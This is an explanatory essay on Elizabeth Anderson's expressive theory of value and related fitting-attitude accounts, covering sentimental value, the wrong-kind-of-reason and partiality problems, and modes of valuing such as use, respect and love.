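# Expressive theories of value: respect, love, use and other ways of valuing

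## Background: value, desire and the view Anderson opposed

An expressive theory of value explains what is good in terms of the attitudes it makes sense to take toward people and things, and it counts conduct as rational when the conduct adequately expresses them. The leading example is the theory that the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson set out in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993). Early in the book she describes an ugly, useless bracelet that its owner cherishes because a friend gave it to her. The owner's attachment to the bracelet makes sense as part of her attachment to the friend. In a passage that Adrian Piper quotes in *Making Sense of Value* (1996), a review of the book, Anderson adds that it would make sense to stop cherishing the bracelet if the two friends became enemies.

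The owner already has the bracelet, so "wanting" is a poor word for her attitude toward it. She cherishes it, as shown by the care she takes of it and her dismay when she thinks she has lost it. She also has desires about it, for instance that nobody throw it away, but she has them because she cherishes it. People also have desires that they regard as a mere nuisance. Another of Anderson's examples is the desire to linger on the telephone instead of getting on with the evening. Valuing, as Anderson uses the word, is a lasting set of favorable attitudes that shapes what a person notices, feels and does. Some philosophers tie valuing more closely to desire. David Lewis, whose view Levi Tenen discusses in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ* (2022), held that to value a thing is to desire to desire it.

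The bracelet also shows that extrinsic value differs from usefulness. A thing has extrinsic value when its value depends on the value of something else. A hammer has it because of the things it can mend. The bracelet has it because of the friend, although it is not a means to the friend or to anything else. The friend has intrinsic value in Anderson's sense, meaning that it makes sense to value her in herself, apart from valuing anything else. *Disanalogy between instrumental value* (2011), a short blog post on the example, adds another difference. Food is useful to a person who wants to stay alive even if she does not know she needs it. If we are asking only what people value, a bracelet that nobody cherishes has no such value for its owner to discover.

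Guy Fletcher argues in *Sentimental Value* (2009) that a keepsake like the bracelet is not merely useful as a source of pleasure or happy memories. If it were only a means to pleasure, its owner should be willing to swap it for anything that gave her slightly more pleasure, and she should feel no regret, since she would have gained more of the same good. People refuse such swaps, and when a large enough offer does persuade them, their regret seems reasonable. Fletcher also notes that people often keep the belongings of dead friends and relatives even though they know they would be less unhappy without them.

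The painful keepsakes are better evidence than the refusal to swap, because a thing can be irreplaceable and still matter only for what it brings about. Tenen imagines a woman, Candace, who loses a ring while moving house. The ring was a gift to her partner from her partner's grandmother. Candace cares about it only for the joy and sense of connection it brings her partner, yet no other ring will do. An object that makes its owner sadder is much harder to describe as a means to her happiness.

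Fletcher's account gives less support to the other half of Anderson's example, the part about enemies. He holds that sentimental value can outlast the feelings that produced it. A place or a present may keep its sentimental value even when former lovers are indifferent to each other, or worse. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Anderson's claim that it would make sense to stop cherishing the bracelet doesn't imply that it would be senseless to go on. An owner who goes on may still value the friendship as it once was, if not the former friend. Anderson's account does require that there be something of this sort for the owner to value, since without the friend and the memory of the friendship, the bracelet is only an ugly bracelet.

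Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen argue in *A Distinction in Value* (1999) that a dress of Princess Diana's may be valuable for its own sake because of its relation to her. They would presumably say the same of the bracelet. This is compatible with calling the bracelet's value extrinsic, since "extrinsic" means that the value depends on something else, and "for its own sake" means that the bracelet is not valued merely as a means.

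### Preferences, outcomes and the most good

Economists and many philosophers describe what matters to people in terms of preferences, which are rankings of one option above another. This vocabulary has no obvious place for cherishing. The bracelet's owner may prefer keeping it to swapping it for a handsome one, and prefer swapping it to throwing it away. A dealer who has heard that ugly bracelets are about to become fashionable may have the same preferences, because a preference does not include the reason for it.

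A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so as to represent a person's preferences, provided that these are complete (she can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them) and consistent (if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C). For the owner, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 would do for keeping, swapping and throwing away. So would 100, 7 and 0, since only the order matters. Gambles call for more. Suppose that she is indifferent between a certain swap and the toss of a fair coin that decides whether she keeps the bracelet or throws it away. Then the utility of the swap has to lie exactly halfway between the other two:

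u(swap) = ½ u(keep) + ½ u(throw away)

The numbers now carry information about how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. They still do not distinguish her from the dealer.

Preferences range over states of affairs, which are ways things are or could be. A state of affairs is what a "that" clause picks out, such as *that my friend is well*, as opposed to my friend. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen point out that someone who says she prefers an apple to an orange really prefers having or eating the apple. They suggest several reasons why so many philosophers have taken states of affairs to be the only things of ultimate value. One is that if being valuable means being worth preferring or worth promoting, only states of affairs qualify, because nobody can promote a friend in the relevant sense, only bring it about that she is well or that she exists. Another is that logicians have worked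 out the grammar of "it is good that" in some detail. A third is that value is easier to add up when everything that has it is of one kind. Anderson thinks this view reverses the proper order, and that it makes sense to care about most states of affairs only because it makes sense to care about the people, animals and things in them.

Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or rational according to the value of the outcomes they produce. In the basic form given in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, whether an act is right depends entirely on whether its consequences are intrinsically better than those of any alternative. This view doesn't specify which consequences are good. Jeremy Bentham, a founder of utilitarianism, thought pleasure was the only fundamental good, while other consequentialists recognize additional ones.

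The view Anderson opposed combines several claims: there is one basic response to value, which is desire or pleasure; goods differ only in how much of it they merit; and reason tells us to get the most. Bentham comes close to holding all of these claims. Others hold only some of them, and the encyclopedia's entry *Value Pluralism* (2006) helps explain how the claims can be separated. G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) shaped the modern discussion of intrinsic value, thought that all good things share a single property of goodness and that we compare them by its amount, but he denied that the goodness of a whole is always the sum of the goodness of its parts. John Stuart Mill ranked the pleasures of the intellect above any quantity of bodily pleasure, so readers disagree about whether he believed in one ultimate good or two. The economist Amartya Sen has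 proposed that utilitarians treat utility as a vector, with several dimensions of quality, instead of a single quantity. An argument against one of the claims therefore need not apply to a philosopher who holds only the others. Anderson's case against maximizing, for instance, relies on the claim that some goods share no common scale, and it has to be assessed separately.

Anderson argues against the idea of a single response by appealing first to ordinary experience. People find a dessert delectable, a joke hilarious, a speech boring and a revolution liberating, and each of these words goes with a different response. She then warns that anyone who really came to understand herself as having only one response would "hopelessly impoverish" her capacity to respond to things at all. The standard reply draws on consequentialism. Consequentialists commonly distinguish the test that makes an act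 right from the method by which people should decide what to do, and they may recommend whatever habits of thought and feeling work best. A monist could likewise leave people their delight and awe, and use the single scale only in the theory. This reply succeeds if a theory of value may be separate from the thoughts of the people who live by it, but Anderson denies that it may. She takes judgments of value to be attempts to make sense of our own responses, so on her view a theory that people could not use to understand themselves would fail at its purpose.

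### Anderson and her sources

Anderson earned her first degree in philosophy, with a minor in economics, from Swarthmore College in 1981 and her doctorate from Harvard in 1987. She has taught at the University of Michigan ever since. Her curriculum vitae lists *Value in Ethics and Economics* as her first book. Later books, including *The Imperative of Integration* (2010) and *Private Government* (2017), deal with racial segregation and the power of employers. In the 1993 book, she aimed to "explain and vindicate" the pluralism of ordinary evaluative thought and to draw out its consequences. Six chapters of theory are followed by three on where markets should stop, which discuss commercial surrogate motherhood and the use of cost–benefit analysis in safety and environmental policy.

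Her account of how goods differ in kind starts from Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant wrote that everything has either a price or a dignity. Something with a price can be replaced by an equivalent, while something with dignity is above all price and has no equivalent. We owe respect to persons, who have dignity, and we may use things that have a price. Respect and use are therefore two ways of valuing, where the opposing view has only one. They differ in kind, since no amount of usefulness gives a thing a claim to respect. But neither fits the bracelet, because its owner will accept no equivalent for it and yet does not owe it the respect she owes a person.

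The form of the theory comes from Franz Brentano, who taught philosophy in Vienna in the late nineteenth century. He held that the good things are exactly those that it is correct to love, and the bad things exactly those that it is correct to hate. According to Steffen Steinert's *Philosophy and Value* (2023), Brentano used "love" and "hate" broadly, to cover favorable and unfavorable attitudes in general. A. C. Ewing, writing in England in the 1940s, defined the good as what ought to be the object of a "pro attitude", a term he used for choice, desire, liking, approval, admiration and other favorable attitudes. Philosophers now call accounts of this kind fitting-attitude analyses, though the entry on them in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* dates the label only to 2004. Anderson says that she follows Brentano and makes two additions. She counts an attitude as correct when it is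 rational, meaning that it makes sense to have it. She also distinguishes among the attitudes, since romantic, parental and fraternal love differ from each other, and respect and admiration are not kinds of love at all. Ewing's term covers much of this variety, but a definition that uses only "pro attitude" can be stated without distinguishing the attitudes it covers.

The third influence is the American pragmatist John Dewey, who shifted attention from values to the activity of valuation. He separated prizing, or holding something dear, from appraising, or judging its worth. Jean De Munck and Bénédicte Zimmermann (2014) take up this distinction in their study of evaluation as practical judgment. Anderson draws a parallel distinction between valuing and evaluating. In one of her examples, a man named Max is absorbed by his own good looks but judges his vanity contemptible. Parents love a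 newborn child without having checked it against any standard. In *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, her article for the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Anderson describes how Dewey gave up the search for one supreme principle and looked instead for a method of improving our value judgments. Much of this approach appears in her 1993 book, where she asks people to justify their attitudes by exchanging reasons with others, not by applying a formula.

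### Many goods and many ways of valuing

Almost everyone agrees that many different things are good. "Pluralism" usually means the view that some of them, such as friendship, knowledge and pleasure, are each good in their own right, rather than all being good for one underlying reason, such as the pleasure they give. The dispute over this view belongs to axiology, the branch of philosophy whose task, according to the encyclopedia's entry *Value Theory* (2008), is primarily to classify which things are good. Anderson also asks how each good thing should be valued, and her thesis is that the right attitudes differ in kind.

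A philosopher can be a pluralist in the familiar sense and still reject that answer. She might list friendship as a basic good, beside knowledge and pleasure, and hold that the proper response to every good is to want as much of it in the world as possible. T. M. Scanlon, in a passage that Thomas Hurka quotes in *Value and Friendship* (2006), observes that nobody shows how much he values friendship by betraying one friend in order to make several new ones. Valuing friendship is primarily a matter of being loyal to the friends one has, looking after their interests and spending time with them. The philosopher is mistaken about how to value friendship, even though she rightly counts it as a good, and adding more goods to her list would not correct the mistake. Conversely, someone could believe that only people ultimately matter, but that they call for love from some, respect from everyone,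 and admiration when they have earned it.

Anderson claims that the plurality of attitudes is more basic than the plurality of standards of goodness, and explains it. She argues that we need many standards because we have many responses to regulate, and the things that properly delight us are mostly not the things that merit respect. A critic could reverse the explanation and say that we respond in different ways because we first notice that things are good in different ways. Anderson's best evidence against this is parents' love for infants. If parents may sensibly love a child who meets no particular standard, then at least one way of valuing does not depend on a standard, and the critic's explanation cannot hold everywhere. It may still hold for admiration, which Anderson herself says depends on the skill and dedication of the athlete or musician.

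One can accept that there are many ways of valuing without accepting the rest of Anderson's theory. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen agree with her that it is fitting to cherish or protect some values and to promote others, and they think this removes the main motive for tracing all value back to states of affairs. But they reject what they call her radical conclusion, that states of affairs never have ultimate value. They think some do, and that wanting a state of affairs to come about is one fitting response to value among others.

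## Valuing as having attitudes that fit their object

Anderson calls her account of value the rational attitude theory. Its central claim is that a thing is valuable if and only if it makes sense for someone to value it. The example of a father who wakes in the night because his four-year-old daughter is coughing helps show what she means by valuing something.

The theory begins with an object, here the girl, and its features. Anyone can see that she is small, funny and easily frightened. Another feature matters especially to her father: she is his daughter. These features make sense of his tenderness toward her, his pride in her and his fear for her. According to Anderson, such attitudes bring with them standards for perception, emotion, deliberation, desire and conduct. A loving father notices the cough, though he sleeps through louder noises from the street. He feels alarmed rather than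 annoyed. In deciding whether to call a doctor, he gives little thought to his own lost sleep. He wants her to get well for her own sake, not just so that the house will be quiet, and he gets up to tend to her. The judgment that she is valuable comes last. It is the judgment that it makes sense to value her, and a stranger could make it without loving her.

None of these responses would amount to love by itself. In Piper's view, parents do not value their children at all if they take pride in the children's achievements but feel only indifference or some regret when the children are in danger. A desire is not enough either. A babysitter who worries about her reputation may want the girl to be safe as much as the father does, but only until her shift ends. Feelings also come and go, but the father still loves his daughter when he is asleep or furious with her.

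A father's love for his daughter is the obvious explanation for why his many desires about her come as a set, and why we expect a man who has some of them to have the rest. Someone who thinks that valuing is just desiring could say that he values her if he has enough of these desires and they last, but they would still have to explain why the desires go together.

Piper points out that we use a concept like love both to identify which pattern of responses counts as love and to judge how well a particular parent's responses meet that standard. So a father who forgets the school play has loved his daughter badly that day, but if he falls short often enough, it becomes doubtful whether he loves her. The theory doesn't require a sharp line between loving badly and not loving, and there isn't one.

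According to Piper, Anderson uses "makes sense" in two ways. Sometimes an attitude makes sense when we can explain it well enough to find it intelligible. For example, a man's devotion to a guru who is swindling him may make sense in this way once we learn about his childhood. At other times, Anderson means that there is good reason to have the attitude. Anderson's theory only works with this second meaning, since the first would make the guru valuable too. The second meaning also fits Anderson's explicit definition, on which to judge that an attitude makes sense is to judge that people would endorse it from a point of view they could reach together by exchanging reasons.

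### Wanting, valuing and believing valuable

Wanting a thing, valuing it and believing it valuable usually go together, so they are easy to confuse. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (2004), in *The Strike of the Demon*, quote a passage in which Anderson distinguishes being aroused by a thing (for example, finding it inspiring or awesome) from both valuing it and judging it valuable.

A bare desire does not show that its object is worth anything. Russell, in *Reason and Value*, a review of essays on the philosopher Joseph Raz, imagines someone who wants to harm himself, but not as a penance, to help anyone, or for any other purpose. The desire gives him no reason to do it. Ruth Chang, one of the essayists, thinks that other desires do give reasons. If I feel like Chinese food tonight and not Italian, that is some reason to go to the Chinese restaurant. Russell agrees with her about innocent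 desires like this one. But a diner can have such a reason without valuing Chinese food in Anderson's sense, since he may never want it again.

People can also believe that a thing is valuable without valuing it. In *Ethics, Fitting Attitudes, and Practical Reason*, Nye (2009) describes a deeply depressed person who still thinks that knowledge is good and that she should want it, but has no desire for it. This can happen without depression too, since most of us believe that archaeology is valuable but rarely think about it. Nye regards such failures as exceptions, however. He holds that a judgment about what to feel always puts some pressure on our feelings, and that a state of mind that put no pressure on them would not count as such a judgment. The opposite failure is to value something without believing that it merits being valued, as Anderson's Max does when he is vain about his looks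 but despises his vanity.

The depressed woman and Max show how Anderson's account of valuing differs from Scanlon's. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon proposed that people value a thing when they take themselves to have reasons to view it favorably and to act accordingly. The depressed woman takes herself to have such reasons but has lost the attitudes, so she still values knowledge by Scanlon's definition but not by Anderson's. Max has the attitudes but sees no good reason for them, so he values his looks only by Anderson's definition.

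Samuel Scheffler's essay *Valuing* (2010) combines the two ideas. On his account, someone who values a thing believes it is valuable, is susceptible to various emotions about it, experiences those emotions as appropriate, and tends to treat considerations about it as reasons for action. The depressed woman lacks the emotions, and Max has them but does not find them appropriate, so on this account neither of them values anything in these cases.

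In *Love as Valuing a Relationship* (2003), Niko Kolodny likewise holds that valuing requires both emotional vulnerability and the belief that one has reason for it. He adds that when we love someone, the reason is our relationship with them. A father loves his daughter because she is his daughter, not because of qualities that another child might have more of. If Kolodny is right, the parents in Anderson's example need no standard of merit to love their newborn, but they do have a reason, which is that the child is theirs. Anderson can accept this if being someone's child counts as one of the features that make sense of love.

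Rossi and colleagues object to all the usual accounts of valuing, which identify it with desire, belief, care or some combination of them. They argue that to value something is to have a sentiment toward it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. Their view is close to Anderson's pluralism, although she gives deliberation and conduct a larger role.

Whether Max values his looks is partly a question of how to use the word "value". But the answer matters more to Anderson than to Scheffler, because she wants to explain what it is for a thing to be valuable by saying that it makes sense to value it. If valuing included the belief that the thing is valuable, her explanation would be circular. So she has good reason to leave the belief out, even if this means counting some people as valuing things against their better judgment.

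Scanlon is closer to Anderson on value than on valuing. He thinks that to call a thing valuable is to say that it has other properties that give people reasons to respond to it favorably. McHugh and Way, in *Fittingness First*, illustrate this with a scientific discovery that helps us understand the causes of cancer. We have reason to applaud the discovery because it helps us understand those causes, and its being a good discovery gives us no further reason. Philosophers call this the buck-passing account because it shifts the source of reasons from a thing's goodness to the properties that make it good.

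The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives an argument from economy for explaining value by fitting attitudes, although it may seem more natural to say that it makes sense to admire a person because she is admirable. If we explain fitting admiration by admirability, fitting love by lovability and fitting shame by shamefulness, we end up with a long list of basic evaluative facts. Anderson and Scanlon need only a single relation between attitudes and their objects. That is an advantage if we understand the relation well enough, which the critics doubt.

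### A demon who demands admiration

Roger Crisp imagined an evil demon who will inflict severe pain on you unless you prefer a certain saucer of mud. The threat gives you an excellent reason to prefer the mud, but it does not make the mud any better. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen changed the example so that the demon demands admiration for himself. His threat seems to be a strong reason to admire him, but it does not make him admirable. This is the wrong-kind-of-reason problem, and it affects the buck-passing account. It also affects Anderson's view if, as Piper reads her, an attitude makes sense when the balance of reasons prescribes it, because the prospect of torture outweighs most other reasons.

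The problem also arises without demons. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for its own sake, may notice that people who pursue nothing but pleasure get little of it. He then has reason to care about knowledge or freedom for its own sake, although he thinks neither is good for its own sake. Hedonism may well be false, but a definition of "valuable" shouldn't be enough to refute it.

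Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen argue that we cannot rule out the threat by counting only facts about the object and ignoring facts about the attitude, such as its usefulness. The British philosopher Derek Parfit drew a distinction of this kind between reasons for desires. They answer that any fact about an attitude has a counterpart about its object. If preferring the mud would save you pain, then the mud is such that preferring it would save you pain. This looks like a verbal trick, and one could exclude it by counting only genuine properties of the object. That restriction would still not exclude the demon's readiness to hurt people who do not admire him, which is a genuine property of his.

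Parfit and Allan Gibbard would instead reply that the threat is a reason to *want* to admire the demon, and to bring this about if you can, perhaps with the help of a hypnotist, but not a reason to admire him. McHugh and Way compare an incentive to have a headache, which can give you reason to want one and to cause one, although strictly speaking there are no reasons *for* a headache. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen object that the demon rewards admiration, not the wish for it. If useful consequences can give us reasons for actions, they see no ground for treating attitudes differently.

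On the solution Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen find most attractive, a reason of the right kind must both justify the attitude and appear within it as its ground. When someone admires a nurse for her patience, her patience meets both conditions. Someone who makes himself admire the demon to escape torture will presumably admire him for something other than the threat, such as his singing voice. They concede that the proposal fails in certain special cases, and they end by doubting whether the problem has a fully general solution.

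McHugh and Way trace the trouble to the attempt to explain fittingness in terms of reasons. They instead explain reasons in terms of fittingness, taking as basic the relation between an attitude and an object that merits it. They suggest that admiration has its own standard. A person is fit to admire if he has enough of certain features, which may include humility and concern for others. The demon has little of either, and the good that admiring him would do does not make him fit to admire, just as a bribe to believe that the moon is made of cheese would not make the belief correct.

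They then define reasons in terms of fittingness. A fact is a reason for a response if it can be a premise of good reasoning from fitting responses to that response. Roughly, reasoning is good if, other things being equal, it leads from fitting responses to another fitting response. A woman who correctly believes that she promised to meet a friend for lunch can reason from this belief to an intention to go. Other things would not be equal if she could save someone's life by missing lunch.

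The definition is still too broad. Since 79 is necessarily prime, the step from "grass is green" to "79 is prime" can never lead from a true belief to a false one, but the color of grass is no reason to believe anything about 79. McHugh and Way therefore add that it must be possible to reach the conclusion by reasoning competently, with some sensitivity to the fact that the step preserves fittingness. Nobody could take this step competently without already knowing that 79 is prime.

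On their definition, the demon's threat is no reason to admire him. The belief that he will hurt you unless you admire him is true, and therefore fitting, but admiring him is not fitting, so reasoning from the belief to the admiration does not preserve fittingness. Good reasoning can, however, lead from the same belief to an intention to get yourself to admire him. Parfit and Gibbard said something very similar, and the definition now explains it.

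Of the available replies, this one serves Anderson best, and it requires her to concede little. She can say that an attitude makes sense when its object merits it. However, she would have to say more about how people exchange reasons. If everyone in the conversation knows that admiring the demon would save lives, they must set this fact aside when they ask whether he merits admiration, and she would need to explain what entitles them to do so. *The Wrong Kind of Reasons*, by Nye, raises a similar worry about fitting-attitude theories in general, which is that without a further account it is unclear what separates the considerations that bear on fit from the rest. Other critics' claim that they have no grasp of fittingness apart from such theories seems exaggerated, since employees with no interest in philosophy know the difference between a funny joke and a joke that they had better laugh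 at because the boss told it.

### A father's partiality

Fitting-attitude theorists also want to explain comparisons, and a natural way to do it is this:

x is better than y if and only if it is fitting for anyone to prefer x to y.

Suppose a boat has capsized, and there is time to rescue either the father's daughter or two other children. Most people would agree that, other things being equal, it is better for two children to live than one. According to the definition, it is then fitting for anyone, including the father, to prefer that the two live. But it is surely fitting for him to prefer that his daughter live. This is the partiality problem, and it arises even with one child on each side. The outcomes then seem equally good, so it should be fitting for everyone to be indifferent between them, but the father would again be an exception.

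Jonas Olson has argued that this is another case of the wrong kind of reason. On his view, the fact that she is his daughter may give the father a reason for his preference without making it fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two differences. Even philosophers who deny that the demon's threat is a reason to value anything find it hard to deny that a personal tie is a reason for partiality. And unlike the threat, which merits nothing, the tie does seem to merit the preference. Kolodny's account makes Olson's reply look even weaker. If the relationship makes sense of the father's love, it can hardly be irrelevant to whether the accompanying preference is fitting.

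Michael Smith would give up the assumption that "better" is the same for everyone, so that one outcome can be better relative to the father and the other better relative to a passer-by. Most philosophers are unwilling to give it up. A smaller change is to define the better outcome as the one that it is fitting for someone with no special tie to anybody involved to prefer. The passer-by should then hope that the two children live, and the father may hope otherwise without being wrong about which outcome is better. The attitude of a person who has never met the girl determines only how good the outcomes are when we leave personal ties out, not what the father should feel.

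In *Value and Idiosyncratic Fitting Attitudes*, McHugh and Way (2021) argue that people who define value by reasons have a solution to the partiality problem, and that people who define it by fittingness can adopt a broadly similar one. If so, the partiality problem is no reason to return to defining value by reasons, which would bring back the demon problem. According to the encyclopedia's entry, though, no solution is widely accepted yet.

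Anderson is less vulnerable to this objection than most, because her formula concerns what it makes sense for *someone* to value. It makes sense for the father to love his daughter, so she is valuable. The other two children are valuable too, and it makes sense for their own parents to love them as he loves her. All three merit respect from everyone. None of this implies a ranking of value, so Anderson would need to add something to her account to say that it is better for two children to live than for one.

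The word "someone" raises a separate puzzle. In an example in the spirit of Krister Bykvist's work, a world contains happy egrets but nobody, past, present or future, who can value anything. The egrets' pleasure still seems good. The most popular reply is that it is fitting for us, who do exist, to value that pleasure when we consider such a world.

### The charge of circularity

W. D. Ross made an early form of this charge in 1939. He thought that to admire something is partly to think that it is good. If we define the good as what is worthy of admiration, we are therefore defining it as what is worthy of being thought good, which is circular. Ewing replied that we admire things for their factual characteristics. Someone can admire a rescue for how far the rescuer swam and how cold the water was, without also thinking that the rescue was good.

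Anderson's example of the newborn supports Ewing's reply about love, since the parents love the child without having made any favorable judgment. The reply is less secure for admiration. A person who admires a violinist presumably thinks that she plays well, and Ewing was trying to do without words like "well". Ewing would have to add that the admirer could, with enough patience, describe what he admires in terms of pitch and timing.

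An otherwise appealing answer to the demon risks the same circularity. On this view, an attitude is fitting when it represents its object accurately, as fear of a dog is fitting if the dog is dangerous. But if admiration represents its object as admirable, the view explains the admirable in terms of itself. McHugh and Way's standard for admiration avoids this only if its list consists of features like humility and does not include "admirable".

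Some philosophers accept the circularity but deny that it does any harm. David Wiggins thinks that explaining value through our feelings teaches us something about it, even if the explanation leads back to the concept of value. O. K. Bouwsma reports that in 1949 Wittgenstein shook his head over Ewing's definition of the good as what it is right to admire, saying that the three concepts were all vague and that Ewing had made a soft ball out of three pieces of mud. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this is unfair, because even if the concepts are vague, it is informative to learn that they have to fit together in this way.

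They are more troubled by the question of what makes an attitude favorable. If there is reason to admire a thing, it must be valuable, but there can be reason to examine or reflect on a thing that has no value. It would be circular to say that admiration, love and respect differ from reflection because they are the attitudes that valuable things merit. Perhaps they all contain some element of desire or liking. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen suspect that there may be no common element, only a network of resemblances without clear borders. Bykvist (2009), in *No good fit*, observes that philosophers have given this problem much less attention than they have given the demon.

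If we find no general answer, we can still define particular values one at a time: the admirable in terms of admiration, the desirable in terms of desire, the trustworthy in terms of trust. We can understand what it is for someone to merit our trust without knowing what makes trust a favorable attitude. This approach suits Anderson better than it suits a philosopher mainly interested in goodness as such, because she already holds that love, respect and admiration have different standards. Her general formula would become a summary of many narrower ones, and the main task would be to say, for each mode of valuing, what merits it and what it requires of us.

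## Use, respect, love and other modes of valuing

Anderson pairs modes of valuing with the things that merit them. Useful things merit use, beautiful things appreciation, sentient beings consideration, rational beings respect, and virtuous people admiration. Love and honor are harder to place, since people love what is theirs whether or not it is especially good, and honor depends heavily on custom. One thing can merit several modes at once. A farmer may use a horse to pull a cart, appreciate how it moves, show it consideration by resting it in the heat, and love it.

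In typical cases, the modes differ as follows:

| Mode | Typical objects | What the person who values does | Would an equivalent do? | Typical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Tools, materials, services | Looks for what serves her purposes | Yes | Waste; using what merits more than use |
| Appreciation | Beautiful or finely made things | Looks or listens closely, with delight | Only in part | Inattention; thinking only of the price |
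| Consideration | Creatures that can suffer | Notices how they feel and adjusts her conduct | Disputed | Cruelty, thoughtlessness |
| Respect | Persons | Reasons with them and leaves them their own decisions | No, but all persons merit the same | Manipulation, contempt |
| Love | Particular people and animals | Cares how they fare, for their own sake | No | Neglect; readiness to exchange them |
| Admiration | People of unusual skill or character | Studies what they do well, and may try to match it | No, but someone better may merit more | Envy, flattery |
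| Honor | Achievements, offices, the dead | Shows esteem in ways that others recognize | For an office, yes; for a deed, no | Insult, empty ceremony |

### Use, appreciation and consideration

A carpenter who uses a chisel cares whether it is sharp. She is annoyed if it breaks, but she doesn't grieve, and an equally good chisel fully replaces it. Anderson regards use as a lower mode than respect because users subordinate the thing to their own purposes, and she counts buying and selling as forms of use. People can use a thing badly by being careless with it, for instance by leaving a chisel out in the rain. It is usually worse to use something that merits another kind of valuing, as when a man keeps up with an old friend only to be introduced to other people.

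Using a person is not always wrong. Kant forbade treating people *merely* as means, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* distinguishes from other ways of using them. A passenger can use a bus driver to get to work while respecting him. If she invented a medical emergency to get a free ride, she would be treating him more like a tool.

Someone who appreciates a painting keeps looking at it after she knows what it depicts. She enjoys noticing how the painter handled the light. An investor who keeps the same painting in a vault is only using it. If a museum replaced the painting with one just as beautiful, regular visitors would have as much to appreciate as before, but they could reasonably miss the old one. Still, appreciation ties them to the painting less closely than love would, because a visitor who has looked long enough can move on to the next room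 without being disloyal.

We show consideration to creatures for whom things can go well or badly from their own point of view. A considerate passenger lowers her voice when she sees that the man opposite is trying to sleep. She needn't like him or think well of him. She could not show consideration to a painting, although she could take care of one.

Respect requires more than being considerate. Suppose a conference organizer sees that a speaker is dreadfully nervous and quietly takes her off the program. The organizer noticed how she felt and tried to spare her, but whether to speak was her decision, and the organizer should have asked her.

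### Two kinds of respect

People say that everyone deserves respect, and also that respect has to be earned. Stephen Darwall, in *Two Kinds of Respect* (1977), showed how both can be true. *Recognition respect* means giving some fact its proper weight when deciding what to do. The organizer failed to give proper weight to the fact that the speaker was a person who could make up her own mind. *Appraisal respect* is a favorable assessment of someone's character, or of how she conducts herself in some pursuit. We may admire a tennis player's superb strokes but lack appraisal respect for her as a player because she cheats on line calls.

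Appraisal respect comes in degrees, and some people merit none, whereas recognition respect for persons as persons has no degrees. A judge may think a robber contemptible, but she must hear his defense as patiently as she would hear anyone's. Recognition respect also consists in how one deliberates and acts, while appraisal respect needn't affect what anyone does. Someone can think very highly of a colleague and never have occasion to act on it.

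Anderson's "respect" is closer to recognition respect, but not quite the same. A sailor who gives due weight to a storm's force when she plans her route has recognition respect for the storm, but she does not value it. Similarly, an official could give every applicant's rights their proper weight without caring about any of the applicants. If he would feel nothing on learning that he had humiliated one of them by mistake, he does not respect them in Anderson's sense, because valuing includes emotions as well as correct conduct. Whether he owes them those emotions is a separate question.

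Kant held that persons have no equivalent, so it would be wrong to sacrifice one person on the ground that another just as good will take her place. But respect, unlike love, is the same for everybody. When one applicant leaves and the next comes in, an official should respect the second exactly as he respected the first.

### What love responds to

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Anderson's remark that parents should not direct their love toward an "aggregate child collective". Parents who did would be willing to trade one child for another whenever this benefited the collective. Philosophers agree that love isn't like this, but they disagree about which features of the loved person, or of her connection with the lover, make love appropriate.

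According to David Velleman's *Love as a Moral Emotion* (1999), love responds to a person's worth, the same worth that Kant called dignity and that every rational being has. When we respect someone, our awareness of her worth checks our selfishness and stops us from merely using her. When we love someone, our awareness of the same worth checks our tendency to protect ourselves emotionally, so we let her affect us. Velleman denies that love must involve wanting someone's company, since people often love a cranky grandfather they can't stand to be with. He regards respect as the least that a person's worth requires of us, and love as an optional response that goes further.

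Velleman holds that everyone has the same worth, so he has to explain why we love so few people. He answers that we see a person's worth only through her face, her voice and the way she does things, and that only some people's ways of being themselves let us see it. We love her for that worth rather than for her face or voice, so another woman with a lovelier voice could not replace her. Someone of equal worth could not replace her either, because this worth is dignity, a kind of value that we should respond to by appreciating the person for herself, not by comparing her with others.

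Kolodny thinks that Velleman may explain why a father does love his own daughter and not the girl next door, but not why he *should* love his daughter. It seems that something would be wrong with him if he didn't. Yet the girl next door has the same worth, so if worth were the whole reason for love, his indifference to his daughter would be no more of a fault than his indifference to the other girl. Kolodny's view that the reason is the relationship explains why it is a greater fault. It also explains why an exact replica could not replace the daughter, since the replica would have her qualities and her worth, but the father would not have brought the replica up.

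One objection to Kolodny is that people sometimes love someone with whom they have no relationship. He can say that someone who falls for a colleague he has barely spoken to is infatuated, or wants a relationship, but does not yet love her. This is plausible if the feeling has lasted a week, but less plausible if it has lasted twenty years. Another objection is that his view directs love at the wrong object, because people hope to be loved for themselves, not for a relationship they are in. Kolodny replies that the lover does value the relationship, but that it is also a reason to value the *person* for her own sake. The father, for example, can think about his daughter's cough all night without thinking about his relationship to her.

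Kolodny's view explains parents' love for a newborn better than Velleman's does. A newborn cannot yet reason, so Velleman would have to say that the parents are responding to a rational nature the baby has only in prospect, which is hard to believe. Velleman's view also seems unable to count a farmer's attachment to a horse as love in the same sense. But Kolodny cannot leave personal worth out altogether. He doesn't think that every relationship is a reason for love, since a woman may have no good reason to love a husband who beats her. Whether a relationship is worth valuing depends largely, at least among adults, on whether the people in it treat each other as persons.

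### When love and respect conflict

An old man with a weak heart swims in the sea every morning. His doctor has explained the danger, and he has decided to carry on. His daughter lies awake worrying, and eventually she tells him, falsely, that the council has closed the beach because of sewage. She notices, feels and wants what we would expect of someone who loves her father, but she has treated his decision as something to get around. A neighbor who tells him frankly that he is taking a risk, and then says no more, shows him more respect and may not love him at all.

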